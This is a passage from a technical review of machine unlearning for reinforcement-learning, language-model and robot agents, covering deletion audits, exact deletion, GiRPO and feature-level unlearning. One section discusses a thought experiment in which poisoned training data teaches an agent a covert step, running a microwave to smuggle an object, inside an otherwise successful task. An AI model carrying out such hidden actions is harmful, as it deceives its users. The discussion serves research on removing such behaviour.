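That failed test shows why an audit needs comparison trajectories of the right kind. Pan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *TOUR*, built a benchmark for trajectory deletion around such comparisons. It uses the same family of robot datasets, with an exploratory extension to AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. Its central measure is a membership score, which estimates whether a trajectory was in the training data. After unlearning, a lower score can have three explanations:

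- The trajectory's influence has gone.
- The agent still carries traces of it that this particular test misses and another would find.
- The policy has collapsed. It no longer reproduces the forgotten trajectory because it no longer does anything well.

Each part of the benchmark helps to distinguish real deletion from other explanations for a score. Matched controls are trajectories that resemble the forgotten ones but that the agent never trained on, so a difference in score can't merely reflect the policy that collected them. Agents retrained without the forgotten trajectories provide the score to expect after real deletion. Measures of retained performance show whether the agent has collapsed. Several attacks, some of which examine errors in the agent's actions or the network's internal representations, look for traces that a single test would miss.

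With these controls, the ranking of methods changes from one environment to another. Retraining and fine-tuning often preserve useful behaviour better than gradient ascent followed by refitting. TrajDeleter is still a useful comparison but does not consistently beat the other methods under the same audit. Pan and colleagues conclude that a single score based on the likelihood of the agent's actions can overstate how well a deletion worked. TrajAuditor's score uses values instead of likelihoods, so this result doesn't directly refute the 94.8%, but it does make any figure from a single audit hard to rely on.

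Research outside reinforcement learning supports this caution. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) compared approximate unlearning methods for language models with exact retraining. None of the configurations it tested combined undetectable membership, a change specific to the target, and preserved usefulness. A membership score near chance was not enough, because the retrained model was needed to establish what score to expect by chance. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used membership attacks on image and text models to calculate the minimum by which each method falls short of its ideal. Methods with mathematical guarantees did well, while fine-tuning and training the model to do badly on the forget set did poorly. They did not test TrajDeleter, but its first phase resembles training the model to do badly on the forget set.

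### Exact deletion from noisy totals

A deletion that is exact by construction doesn't need an audit to confirm it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora achieve exact deletion for an agent that learns online over T episodes of H steps, with one episode per user. Each deletion therefore still removes a recorded trajectory, even though the dataset is no longer fixed.

The environment has finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A). The learner keeps separate noisy running totals for each combination of time step, state and action. From these it estimates the transition rule and the rewards, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and calculates the policy for the next episode.

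The learner adds noise to the totals for blocks of episodes. To get a noisy total for the first seven episodes, it adds one random number to the total for episodes 1 to 4, another to the total for episodes 5 and 6, and a third to the value for episode 7, then sums the results. It stores the blocks in a binary tree and reuses a block's noise whenever a later total includes that block. One user's data therefore affect only about log₂ T blocks.

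Suppose one block has a true count of 500 visits to some state, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the noisy count is 520. Replacing a user with the dummy user lowers the true count to 499. All later policies depended on the 520, so the learner compares how probable 520 is when the true count is 499 and when it is 500. The ratio is about 0.81, so the learner keeps the 520 with that probability and then tests the next larger block that contains the user. Otherwise, it replaces 520 with its mirror image, 499 + 500 − 520 = 479, and learns again from the first episode after the block. If every block passes, no policy has to change. Averaged over the random choices, this procedure makes the deletion exact.

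More noise makes a failure less likely. The property behind this is stability: a learner is ρ-stable if changing one user's data alters the probability of any outcome by at most ρ. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that noise with a standard deviation of

σ = √(3H × log₂ T) / (√2 × ρ)

is enough for ρ-stability, and that the chance of having to relearn is then at most ρ√(2 log₂ T). With a million episodes of ten steps and ρ = 0.01, that chance is about 6%. The noise in each block, however, has a standard deviation of about 1,700 visits, so the learner can't make use of a state until it has visited it thousands of times.

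### What exactness costs

The price appears in the regret, the total reward that the learner misses by not following the best policy from the first episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that their learner's regret is at most

H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 × S²A/ρ

and that no ρ-stable learner can guarantee less than

H√(SAT) + HSA/ρ

The terms containing ρ represent the reward lost because of deletion. Apart from logarithmic factors, they don't grow with the number of episodes, so the loss per episode eventually becomes negligible, but this may take a very long time. For a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, again with a million episodes of ten steps and ρ = 0.01, the term in the upper bound is about 79 million. The agent could earn at most 10 million in total, so the upper bound is still uninformative at this point. The corresponding term in the lower bound is 100,000,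 or 1% of the maximum. The actual loss could lie anywhere between the two, and closing this gap is one of the problems the paper leaves open.

Storage grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The learner keeps 2SAH + S²AH totals for every block in the tree. For this grid, that is 27,000 numbers per block and tens of billions in all after a million episodes. It is also unknown whether exact unlearning can work with much less storage.

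Relearning also raises a practical problem, because after a failed test the learner has new policies and needs to know how the later users would have responded to them. The mathematical model includes these responses because it defines a user as a complete set of responses to every possible sequence of actions. A simulator can also provide them, but a log of real patients contains only their responses to the treatments they received.

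Offline learning avoids this last problem, since the data don't depend on the policy. For a small, finite set of states, exact offline deletion may not need noise. The developer could subtract the trajectory's counts and recalculate the policy, much as the bandit learner of Ye and colleagues removes a record from an arm's average. This is hard to do for the three robots because their states are continuous. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Agents for such tasks use neural networks to generalise between similar states, and nobody has found a compact set of totals from which to recompute a trained policy network after a deletion.

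Nguyen-Tang and Arora suggest starting with environments in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, because a learner could then store summaries of the features instead of counts. He and Zhang similarly keep running totals for some layers of a world model, but use them to correct predictions rather than a policy. Another option is to accept an approximate guarantee. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) proves such guarantees for online problems without states, using less computation than restarting after each deletion. Its proofs require convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but neural network losses are not convex.

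## Forgetting action sequences in language-model agents

TrajDeleter is designed to make an agent do badly in the states of a forgotten trajectory. But when an agent runs errands, the person requesting the unlearning usually still wants the errand done, just in a different way. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, by Yingdan Shi and Ren Wang, studies this version of the problem. Its agents are language models that read a description of their surroundings, reply with a command such as "go to dresser 1", and then read what happened. The goal is to change the agent's behaviour, and the paper doesn't compare the result with an agent retrained without the unwanted sequence.

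### The microwave argument

Shi and Wang use a thought experiment to justify unlearning whole trajectories. An attacker poisons the training data with a trajectory for the task "put some alarmclock on the desk". The agent completes the task, but between two ordinary steps it runs a microwave, which secretly smuggles out a hidden object. Because the clock ends up on the desk, the trajectory earns its reward, and training reinforces the covert step along with the others. Running a microwave is harmless in itself, so making the agent forget that action would ruin ordinary tasks. Shi and Wang conclude that the trajectory is the smallest meaningful unit of unlearning in their setting.

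Other tasks need the action. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulated household that Shi and Wang use. Of its 3,553 training tasks, 459 ask the agent to heat something, which means putting it in the microwave and switching the microwave on. An agent that could no longer do this would fail about 13% of the tasks.

The claim that the harm lies in the sequence is weaker. Running the microwave is wrong here because nobody asked for anything to be heated. The agent sees the task description at every step, so a test on the current step alone, "runs the microwave during a task that involves no heating", would catch the covert action and leave all 459 heating tasks unaffected. The thought experiment rules out forgetting an action in every situation, but step-level forgetting removes the action only where the step property holds.

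Shi and Wang add that a state in the middle of the poisoned run may resemble a state in some other task. An agent that has picked up an egg and walked to a desk might run the microwave there too. This worry is sensible, but it counts against their choice of the whole trajectory as the unit to forget. In the egg task the agent performs the covert action without the rest of its sequence, and it isn't clear why making the alarm-clock run less likely would prevent that. The experiments don't settle this, because they use ordinary runs as forget trajectories and don't measure whether a single bad action has spread to other tasks.

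### Rules that remember earlier steps

Some harms depend on the order of actions. In a warehouse with one-way traffic, a right turn is fine but two in a row make a U-turn. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) handles such cases with a finite automaton that tracks how much of a forbidden sequence the agent has completed. After one right turn, the automaton disables a second one immediately after it. The rule applies at every step but blocks only the action that would complete the sequence.

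A list of forbidden trajectories can work the same way, since the machine only has to track how many actions of each one the agent has matched so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that enough memory turns a reward that depends on history into an ordinary reward for each step. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a finite machine can't express some rules, such as those that require counting how often the agent has reached a state. But it can handle a finite list of finite sequences.

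Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply rules about the sequence of actions to customer-service agents. For instance, an agent may look up an order only after confirming who the customer is. Before each tool call, their system checks whether the call would break a rule given the record so far, and if so makes the agent choose again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. The check is external to the model, and the agent forgets nothing. Shi and Wang object to such guardrails because the behaviour stays in the weights and can return when somebody bypasses the check. However, a developer could use the same rules during training to decide which steps to penalise.

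Step-level rules can fail when something outside the agent's control can complete the forbidden sequence. In a factory example from Raman and colleagues, a robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up, but another robot may break down and leave the delivery point full. Blocking the last action cannot prevent a late delivery at that point, so the rule has to forbid picking up the item unless the delivery point is already empty.

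Somebody also has to be able to write the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) trains a network to work out which steps were unsafe when people can only say whether a whole run was safe. The network gives each step a log-probability of being safe and adds these up to predict the run's label, so one very unsafe step is enough for it to predict that the run is unsafe. In one task, the hidden rule limited a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps. Policies given the network's summary of the past did better than policies without it in three of the robot tasks. However, the method took about 400,000 recorded runs per task.

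The case for unlearning whole trajectories is therefore mostly practical. A developer may have only one example of what the agent should stop doing, without knowing which step is at fault and without a rule or thousands of labels.

### How GiRPO works

The method in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* is called GiRPO, for Group-injected Relative Policy Optimization. It extends GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that samples several runs of the same task and calculates each run's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. GiRPO adds the unwanted trajectory to the group:

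1. The agent attempts the task G times. GiRPO discards any attempt that happens to repeat the forget trajectory, since a successful repeat would otherwise earn a good reward.
2. For a task with something to forget, GiRPO adds the forget trajectory to the group as though the agent had just produced it.
3. The forget trajectory receives a reward slightly below the worst real run: r_f = (lowest real reward) − δ, where δ is a positive number.
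4. GiRPO calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the real runs only. Each real run has the advantage (r − μ)/σ.
5. The forget trajectory has the advantage (r_f − μ)/σ or −λ, whichever is higher, so its penalty can never exceed λ. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)
6. The update makes the actions of each trajectory more or less likely according to that trajectory's advantage. A further term keeps the policy close to the original one on all other tasks.

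The paper's toy case shows why steps 4 and 5 matter. Four real runs all earn 10, and with δ = 0.1 the forget trajectory gets 9.9. If the developer put all five into ordinary GRPO, the mean would be 9.98 and the standard deviation 0.04, giving each real run an advantage of 0.02/0.04 = +0.5 and the forget trajectory −0.08/0.04 = −2. The update would therefore reinforce all four real runs, even though they did equally well and comparing them teaches the agent nothing. A smaller δ would leave these advantages unchanged, because it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor. If all four runs had failed with a reward of 0, the update would reinforce those failures.

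With separate statistics, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0. The real runs have an advantage of 0, as they would without unlearning. The forget trajectory's advantage would be −0.1 divided by a number close to 0, which is hugely negative, but the limit λ = 0.1 reduces it to −0.1. In a test without this limit, values of δ up to 10 made little difference, but δ = 100 caused the success rate to collapse.

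### One penalty for every step

GiRPO gives every action in the forget trajectory the same advantage. If a poisoned run has nine useful steps and one covert one, all ten get an advantage of −0.1, so training discourages the useful steps along with the covert one.

Research on ordinary GRPO training suggests that penalising failed attempts can also suppress the good steps in them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, trained language models on mathematics problems and found that the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or fell. This happened when wrong answers were nearly right, so that penalising them also penalised reasoning they shared with correct ones. Reducing the penalty on the shared parts improved the results. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization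 Collapse in Agent Search*, found a more severe form of the problem in agents that use a search engine. By training step 140, about 60% of the failed runs began with a search that found the same documents as a successful run. The agents were still losing confidence in these good searches, and training eventually collapsed.

A forget trajectory is an extreme case of a nearly right answer, because it usually completes the task. In the toy case above, the successful runs have an advantage of 0, so nothing in that update raises the probability of the shared steps again. Presumably this corrects itself once some runs start to fail, because the successful runs then have a positive advantage, which makes the steps they need more likely again. The limit on the penalty would then matter because it leaves time for this correction.

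Credit can be assigned more finely on the same two benchmarks that Shi and Wang use. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares the actions taken in states that several runs share, which improved performance over GRPO by more than 12% in ALFWorld and more than 9% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that two states can look the same in summary but leave the agent with different problems to solve. For example, if the summary left out the object, standing at a desk with an egg would look the same as standing there with an alarm clock.

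Shi and Wang consider the single advantage a strength because it suppresses the sequence jointly and keeps the dependencies between its steps. But the loss is an average over separate steps, each conditioned on the history up to that point, and the older unlearning methods they compare against also condition each step on the full history. GiRPO's better results probably have more to do with its agent continuing to attempt the target tasks and earn rewards for other solutions.

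### Results in households and a web shop

The main experiment starts from a three-billion-parameter language model that had already learned ALFWorld's tasks. One setting targets all 650 "Clean" tasks, in which the agent must find an object, wash it and put it somewhere. Each task has one forget trajectory. After unlearning, the agent attempts every task five times. Exact match is the share of attempts that repeat the forget trajectory action for action. For judged similarity, GPT-4o-mini rates how similar the attempt's strategy is to the forget trajectory's.

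| | Success, Clean tasks | Exact match | Judged similarity | Success, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 91.5% | 33.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 85.6% |
| GRPO on other tasks only | 92.2% | 23.4% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| NPO + GRPO | 82.5% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

NPO (negative preference optimization) is a gentler method related to gradient ascent that lowers the probability of unwanted responses relative to the original model. Both methods nearly eliminate exact repetition and have low similarity scores, but only because the agent can no longer clean anything. When the retained data has less weight, gradient ascent also damages tasks the agent was not meant to forget, and success in heating tasks falls from 91.1% to 6.75%.

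GiRPO is the best of these methods at removing the exact sequence while keeping the skill. The comparison is partly unfair to NPO, because its retained data came only from other types of task, so it wasn't trained to keep the cleaning skill. When Shi and Wang also gave NPO alternative solutions to the Clean tasks, its success rate on them recovered to 87.85%, almost as high as GiRPO's. But its exact match was 12.0%, still far above GiRPO's 1.4%, and its success rate on tasks that involve cooling an object fell by 20 points.

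The agent in the GRPO row had no forgetting signal and trained only on other tasks, yet its exact match fell by 10.5 points. A long sequence is easy to disturb, so any further training will break some exact matches. A fairer baseline would be an agent that keeps practising the Clean tasks with ordinary GRPO, but the paper doesn't include one.

The results are weaker when the targets are 100 tasks drawn at random from all six types. GiRPO lowered exact match from 19.0% to 6.7%, but it lowered judged similarity only from 75.4% to 70.4%. GRPO on the other tasks alone gave a similarity of 71.4%, so the forgetting signal accounts for perhaps one point of the drop. This is probably because the agent was still practising hundreds of similar tasks, which preserved its usual strategies.

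The results on WebShop are similar. The agent, a seven-billion-parameter model, has to find and buy a product that fits a description, and 100 of the 1,000 tasks had something to forget. Exact match fell from 19.4% to 3.9% and judged similarity from 86.5% to 79.5%. Success in the target tasks rose from 68.1% to 76.2%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 54.5%. The extra practice probably explains most of the gain from 68.1%, since GRPO on the other tasks alone left success in the target tasks at 62.4%.

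### Successful and failed runs

Of the 650 forget trajectories for the Clean tasks, 595 completed the task and 55 failed. After unlearning, the agent exactly repeated none of the failed trajectories and an average of 9 of the successful ones. Shi and Wang conclude that successful trajectories are harder to unlearn because rewards have embedded them deeply in the policy. This is plausible, but the figures don't include how often the original agent repeated its failed trajectories, and if it rarely did, there was little to forget.

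They also report that the success rate fell from 100% to 92.94% on tasks where the trajectory to be forgotten had succeeded, and rose from 0% to 40% on tasks where it had failed. They attribute the fall to the agent losing the only solution it had learned, and the rise to the agent being steered towards a better approach.

Selection could produce the same pattern. The original agent's success rate of 91.5% matches 595 out of 650, so the 100% and 0% appear to describe the recorded runs used to sort the tasks. Even without editing, an agent whose behaviour varies will score below 100% on new attempts at tasks it happened to complete, and above 0% on those it happened to fail. Running the original agent again on the same two groups of tasks would show how much of each change is due to forgetting. The first row of the table also makes it doubtful that the agent knew only one solution, because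 it succeeded in about nine attempts out of ten but repeated the forget trajectory in only a third of them.

### What remains after the sequence has gone

The alarm-clock task in the paper's appendix shows how an agent can pass the exact-match test while still repeating the run it was meant to forget. That run has four actions: go to the dresser, take the clock, go to the desk, and put the clock down. After unlearning, the agent first goes to a drawer, opens it and finds nothing, then performs the same four actions in the same order.

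Under exact match, this is a complete success, but the result would be the same if the agent looked in an empty drawer and then took every poisoned step in the thought experiment, including running the microwave. The obvious check would be to count how often the agent runs the microwave with nothing to heat, which tests single steps.

Such near-copies are to be expected, because when training penalises one option, the probability it loses moves to others. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, show that the other options gain probability in proportion to how much the model already favours them. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result: if a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what one loses goes to the others in that group.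 If an agent looking for a clock is penalised for "go to the dresser", its next most likely move may well be "go to a drawer". Once the agent has made that move, its history no longer matches the forgotten one. The penalty applied to actions given the old history, so it affects actions given the new history only indirectly, and the agent can return to its old behaviour.

The task itself may force the similarity. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) describes a cleaning task in which the agent must find the object, pick it up, go to a sink or basin, wash it, find the right place and put it there. The judge is told to check whether two runs visit similar places and perform similar actions in a similar order, so any two successful runs will score well above zero. This objection is even stronger for the alarm-clock task. If the only clock is on the dresser, all four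 actions are necessary, and the agent can avoid the forbidden sequence only by adding pointless steps. The paper reports success rates but not the number of steps, so it is unknown how many steps such detours add.

The reply is right that 0% is the wrong target, but it doesn't establish the right one. The original agent's attempts score 83.0% for similarity to the recorded runs, which gives a starting point, but there is no corresponding figure for a competent agent that never learned from those runs. GiRPO's result implies that this figure could be 60.5% or lower for cleaning tasks, since its agent still succeeds at that level of similarity. Without such a comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the remaining 60.5% comes from the demands of the task or from the old habit. Shi and Wang leave for future work a test of whether fine-tuning or a cleverly worded prompt can bring back the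 forgotten sequence.

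## Forgetting single states, observation variables and internal features

GiRPO penalises the useful steps of a trajectory along with the harmful ones. A smaller target might avoid this, and researchers have tried several that are easy to confuse with a step:

- A state, such as a particular cell in a grid, can recur. A step happens once, but an agent may pass through the same state thousands of times and act differently on each visit.
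- An observation variable, such as a position reading, has a value at every step, so forgetting it can change behaviour anywhere.
- An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that tends to accompany something recognisable, such as a gripper closing on an object. It belongs to the agent, not the environment, and two agents that behave identically may have different features.

If a car speeds, the effect of unlearning depends on what it forgets. Forgetting a state might stop it from speeding at one bend. Forgetting the speed variable would probably make things worse, because the car could no longer take its own speed into account. Suppressing an internal feature that accompanies fast driving could reduce speeding everywhere, but only if the feature actually represents speeding.

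### Lowering the value of chosen actions

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues consider an agent that has trained in a single environment and should forget part of it. The request names a trajectory, but the loss treats it as a collection of state-action pairs:

L = E[ Q′(s, a) , for (s, a) in the trajectory ] + E[ |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)| , for all other pairs ]

(The printed loss lacks the absolute value, but the paper's statement of the goal includes it. Without it, training could reduce the loss by lowering every other Q-value too.)

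Unlike their loss for whole environments, which left the agent indifferent between moves, this one lowers only the value of the action in the trajectory. The agent then picks another action, which takes it to different states, and the old trajectory becomes unlikely. The order of the pairs plays no part in the loss, so a developer could equally well apply it to one action in one state, or to every action that leads into an unwanted state. (With a language-model agent, a developer can also try to block a state through the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.)

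In the grid world, the agent earned less reward along the forgotten trajectory and still did well on others. Ye and colleagues show this in a plot but give no numbers in the text. They no longer count steps to the destination, because the aim is now to avoid specific states or actions. Reward also measures this only indirectly, and counting how often the agent still takes the listed actions would be more informative.

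The retention term also causes a problem in the five-cell grid. If a developer lowers the value of moving down in s3 to −1, the agent again moves back and forth between s2 and s3, and this time the loss keeps the outdated estimate for s2 from changing.

### Overwriting, carrying back and optimising again

*Selective Amnesia* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) deals with outdated estimates directly. The agent has to forget an observation variable, such as a faulty sensor or a confidential reading, and then choose the same actions as an agent trained from scratch without it. Retraining is a sounder reference here than in the environment experiments, where the retrained agent picked up the same skills elsewhere. An agent that never receives an input can't rely on it, although it may be able to infer the same information from other inputs, as when a driving agent without a speedometer reading calculates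 its speed from successive positions.

The method works on a Q-table, which stores a separate estimate for each combination of observation and action, and has three stages:

1. Overwrite. The variable has a default value at the start of an episode, such as 0 for a flag. Wherever the variable has changed along a trajectory, the method replaces the Q-value with the one for the same situation with the variable at its default.
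2. Carry back. Starting from the overwritten estimate, the method moves backwards along the trajectory. It recalculates each earlier estimate as the reward for that step plus γ times the new estimate for the next step.
3. Optimise again. The method goes through the same trajectories once more, now using the best available action in each situation instead of the one in the old trajectory. The new policy follows from the resulting table.

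An example with a three-step route shows why the second stage is necessary. A robot can leave by a nearby exit, which earns a reward of 5, or it can walk to a hall, carry a token from there to a door, and open the door. Picking up the token changes a flag from 0 to 1. Opening the door earns 10 with the token and 4 without it. Every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The developer wants to remove the flag and the bonus attached to it.

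| Estimated value | Original | After overwriting | After carrying back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door with the token | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Carry the token from the hall to the door | 9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Walk from the start to the hall | 8.1 | 8.1 | 3.24 |
| Leave by the nearby exit | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Overwriting alone doesn't change the robot's first move. The long route's estimate is still 8.1, against 5 for the exit, so the robot heads for a door that is now worth only 4. Once the method has propagated the change back to earlier states, the long route is worth 3.24 and the robot leaves by the exit, as it would if it had trained without the flag and the bonus.

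The third stage matters for anything before this choice. If the robot had to take one more step to reach the start, carrying back would give that step a value of 0.9 × 3.24, or about 2.9, because it follows the old route. But the robot can now earn 5 from the start, so the correct value is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5.

The example works because the bonus disappears along with the flag. If the developer hid only the flag, a robot with the token would still get a reward of 10 at the door, and overwriting would put the wrong value there. The last stage would then have to relearn that reward from the recorded rewards.

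### Agreement with retraining in three small tables

Yang and colleagues measure success as the share of observations for which the unlearned and retrained policies choose the same action.

In the chain task, an agent moves left or right along six positions to fetch a key at the left end and then unlock a door at the right end. It observes its position and whether it has the key. After the method removed the position, the agent acted exactly as the retrained agent did, moving left without the key and right with it. This behavior is correct, but the test is not very demanding because only two distinct observations remain.

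The second task is a 3 × 3 grid with an exit and a token worth 2. A flag records whether the agent has collected the token. In one version, the agent can no longer observe the flag but can still earn the token's reward. In the other, the token's reward is also removed, so the best policy is to go straight to the exit. Agreement was 100% in both versions.

In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid and receives a large penalty if it falls off one edge. Yang and colleagues added a flag showing whether the agent had visited a certain waypoint, then removed the flag. Across ten independently trained policies, the two policies being compared chose the same action for an average of 85.76% of observations, with a standard deviation of 4.56%.

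It's hard to say how serious this is, because the score counts all disagreements equally. Some may be harmless ties, since "right, then up" and "up, then right" are often equally good in a grid, but others could send the agent off the cliff. Comparing several retrained policies with one another, as Li and colleagues did for robots, would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

All three tasks have small tables of discrete states. The paper's abstract also mentions a version for deep Q-learning, but the reported experiments use only tables. Deep Q-learning differs considerably from the tabular case because a neural network has no separate entry for each state to overwrite, and in a continuous space the agent would rarely meet the listed observation again.

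### Choosing layers in a robot policy

For policies that use large neural networks, developers can instead look for the parts of the network that matter most to the unwanted behaviour. *VLA-Forget* does this by layer. Its main test model is OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters. A vision component processes the camera image, a "projector" converts the result into a form a language model can use, and the language model predicts the arm's next movement.

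The method needs recorded examples of behaviour to forget and behaviour to keep, plus a boundary set of cases that look like the forget set but should stay unchanged. It scores each vision or projector layer as

score = (‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖) × (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))

Here θ stands for the layer's weights. The gradient g_f is the direction of change in those weights that most quickly increases the policy's error on the forget set, and g_r is the same for the retain set. If the two gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0, because damaging the unwanted behaviour in that layer would damage the rest too. A high score means the layer strongly affects the unwanted behaviour and the two sets don't conflict there. For the language model, the score is ‖g_f‖ / ‖g_r‖.

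The method then edits the highest-scoring vision, projector and language layers, in that order. On the forget set, it raises the error and pushes the policy away from its original responses. Elsewhere, it keeps the policy's responses and internal activity close to the original. If the behaviour persists, the method edits another language layer too and continues. The edits are small add-on weights, so a developer can undo them.

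The table shows results for OpenVLA on recordings of real robots. Safety violations are cases where the policy still carries out forbidden behaviour when tested for it. Lost accuracy is the drop in how often the policy predicts the recorded action, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Task success | Safety violations | Accuracy lost, forget set | Accuracy lost, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
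| NPO | 74% | 8% | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| *VLA-Forget*, vision only | 65% | 12% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| *VLA-Forget*, language only | 74% | 8% | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| *VLA-Forget*, projector and language | 77% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| *VLA-Forget*, all three | 78% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The full method forgets about as much as gradient ascent and leaves a far more useful robot. It still loses 0.21 of accuracy on behaviour that should have been kept, which is a lot of over-unlearning for the best method in the comparison. The evidence for editing all three components is also weaker than the paper suggests. Editing vision as well as the other two increased success and reduced violations by one point each, which is within the typical variation of one to three points between training runs.

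*VLA-Forget* also tests the effect of storing the edited weights at lower precision to save memory. With four-bit weights, violations rose from 5% to 8% for the full method and from 5% to 16% for gradient ascent. Rounding the weights adds no information about the forbidden behaviour, so the edits must have left some of that information in the network. The paper does not guarantee erasure, and leaves open whether its method removes knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

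### Choosing features that accompany a failure

A layer contributes to nearly everything a robot does, so editing a feature instead could be more selective. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) targets a failure in which the robot acts as though it had reached a state that it has not. For example, the gripper closes on empty air, moves to the plate and opens as if it were delivering an object.

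To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the policy's internal activity from a small number of active features, here at most 100 out of 4,096. They measure each feature separately in different regions of the camera image, such as the gripper or the target object, and note its peak in each attempt at a task. They then average these peaks over three groups of attempts: failures with hallucination (H), clean successes (C) and other failures (N). Their score for choosing what to forget adds up to

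2.5H − 1.5C − N

A feature with averages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 1.8. One equally active in every kind of failure, with averages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, scores 1.2. The score is therefore higher for features specific to hallucination than for general signs that something has gone wrong. The method picks the five highest-scoring pairs of region and feature to suppress, and another five pairs, which accompany clean success, to strengthen. Training then changes the policy so that the unwanted features become less active in hallucination failures and the wanted ones more active in clean successes.

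| | Attempts with hallucination | Successes without hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 70.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, feature unlearning | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| π0.5, original | 40.0% | 39.0% |
| π0.5, gradient ascent | 60.0% | 3.8% |
| π0.5, feature unlearning | 22.9% | 52.4% |

π0.5 is another robot policy, tested in a different simulator. Averaged over the two policies, hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5% of attempts, and clean success rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. Gradient ascent on the recorded failures made hallucination more common, probably because a robot that can no longer reach the object closes its gripper on air more often. In 50 attempts with a physical arm, feature unlearning raised clean success by 20 percentage points.

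About 89% of previously successful tasks and hallucination-free movements remained so afterwards. The method also turned 40% of failed tasks into successes. When Lee and colleagues averaged features over the whole image instead of separate regions, hallucination fell only to 45.8%, so location within the image mattered. Leaving out the step that strengthens good features made less difference, with hallucination at 36.8% and clean success at 48.3%, so suppression seems to account for most of the gain. However, the study did not compare the method with further training on successful attempts, which might also have reduced hallucination.

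### Can a feature stand for a behaviour?

No list of states captures hallucination, because it can happen in any kitchen and with any object, and closing the gripper may be wrong in the same position where moving closer would be right. Five features were enough to reduce hallucination by more than a third, which suggests that a feature can represent such a behaviour, at least roughly. But a third of the attempts still included hallucination, and work on reading and steering robot policies gives several reasons why features match behaviours imperfectly.

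*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on speed. The researchers looked for neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "fast", and fixed their activity at a chosen level while the robot worked. In simulation, the "fast" groups produced movements that were 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" groups. In the speed test with a physical arm, the arm carried out only the unsteered policy's actions, while the researchers recorded the movements that the steered versions proposed. Steering towards "slow" made the proposed movements smaller, but steering towards "fast" had little effect. The test did not include a complete run under "slow" steering. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that its meaning can shift between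 tasks and models.

A feature can also be much narrower than it looks. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most features corresponded to sequences memorised from particular demonstrations. General features, such as one for grasping, became active in brief bursts across many episodes. Suppressing a memorised feature might remove a habit in one scene but leave it everywhere else. Averaging over many attempts, as Lee and colleagues do, reduces this risk, but a feature that activates very strongly in a few attempts could still score well.

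Continuous quantities add a further difficulty, because some are harder to read from a policy's internal activity than others. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear formulas to read a robot's state from this activity. Readings of the gripper's position had an R² of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect, but readings of the movements that the policy was about to command were much less accurate. Speed is a change in position, so it may be closer in difficulty to those movements, but the study did not test it directly.

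They also used the readings to control behaviour. When a reading leaves its permitted range, their controller makes the smallest internal change that brings it back. This raised the share of attempts in which a robot picked up a coffee mug by the handle from 14% to 74%. The controller guarantees only that the reading stays in range, not that the robot's behaviour does. Limiting the arm's commands directly also worked well for keeping its height within bounds, so a developer may not need an internal feature for a quantity that is easy to measure. The controller acts only at run time, so the old behaviour returns when it is switched off, whereas Lee and colleagues change the weights.

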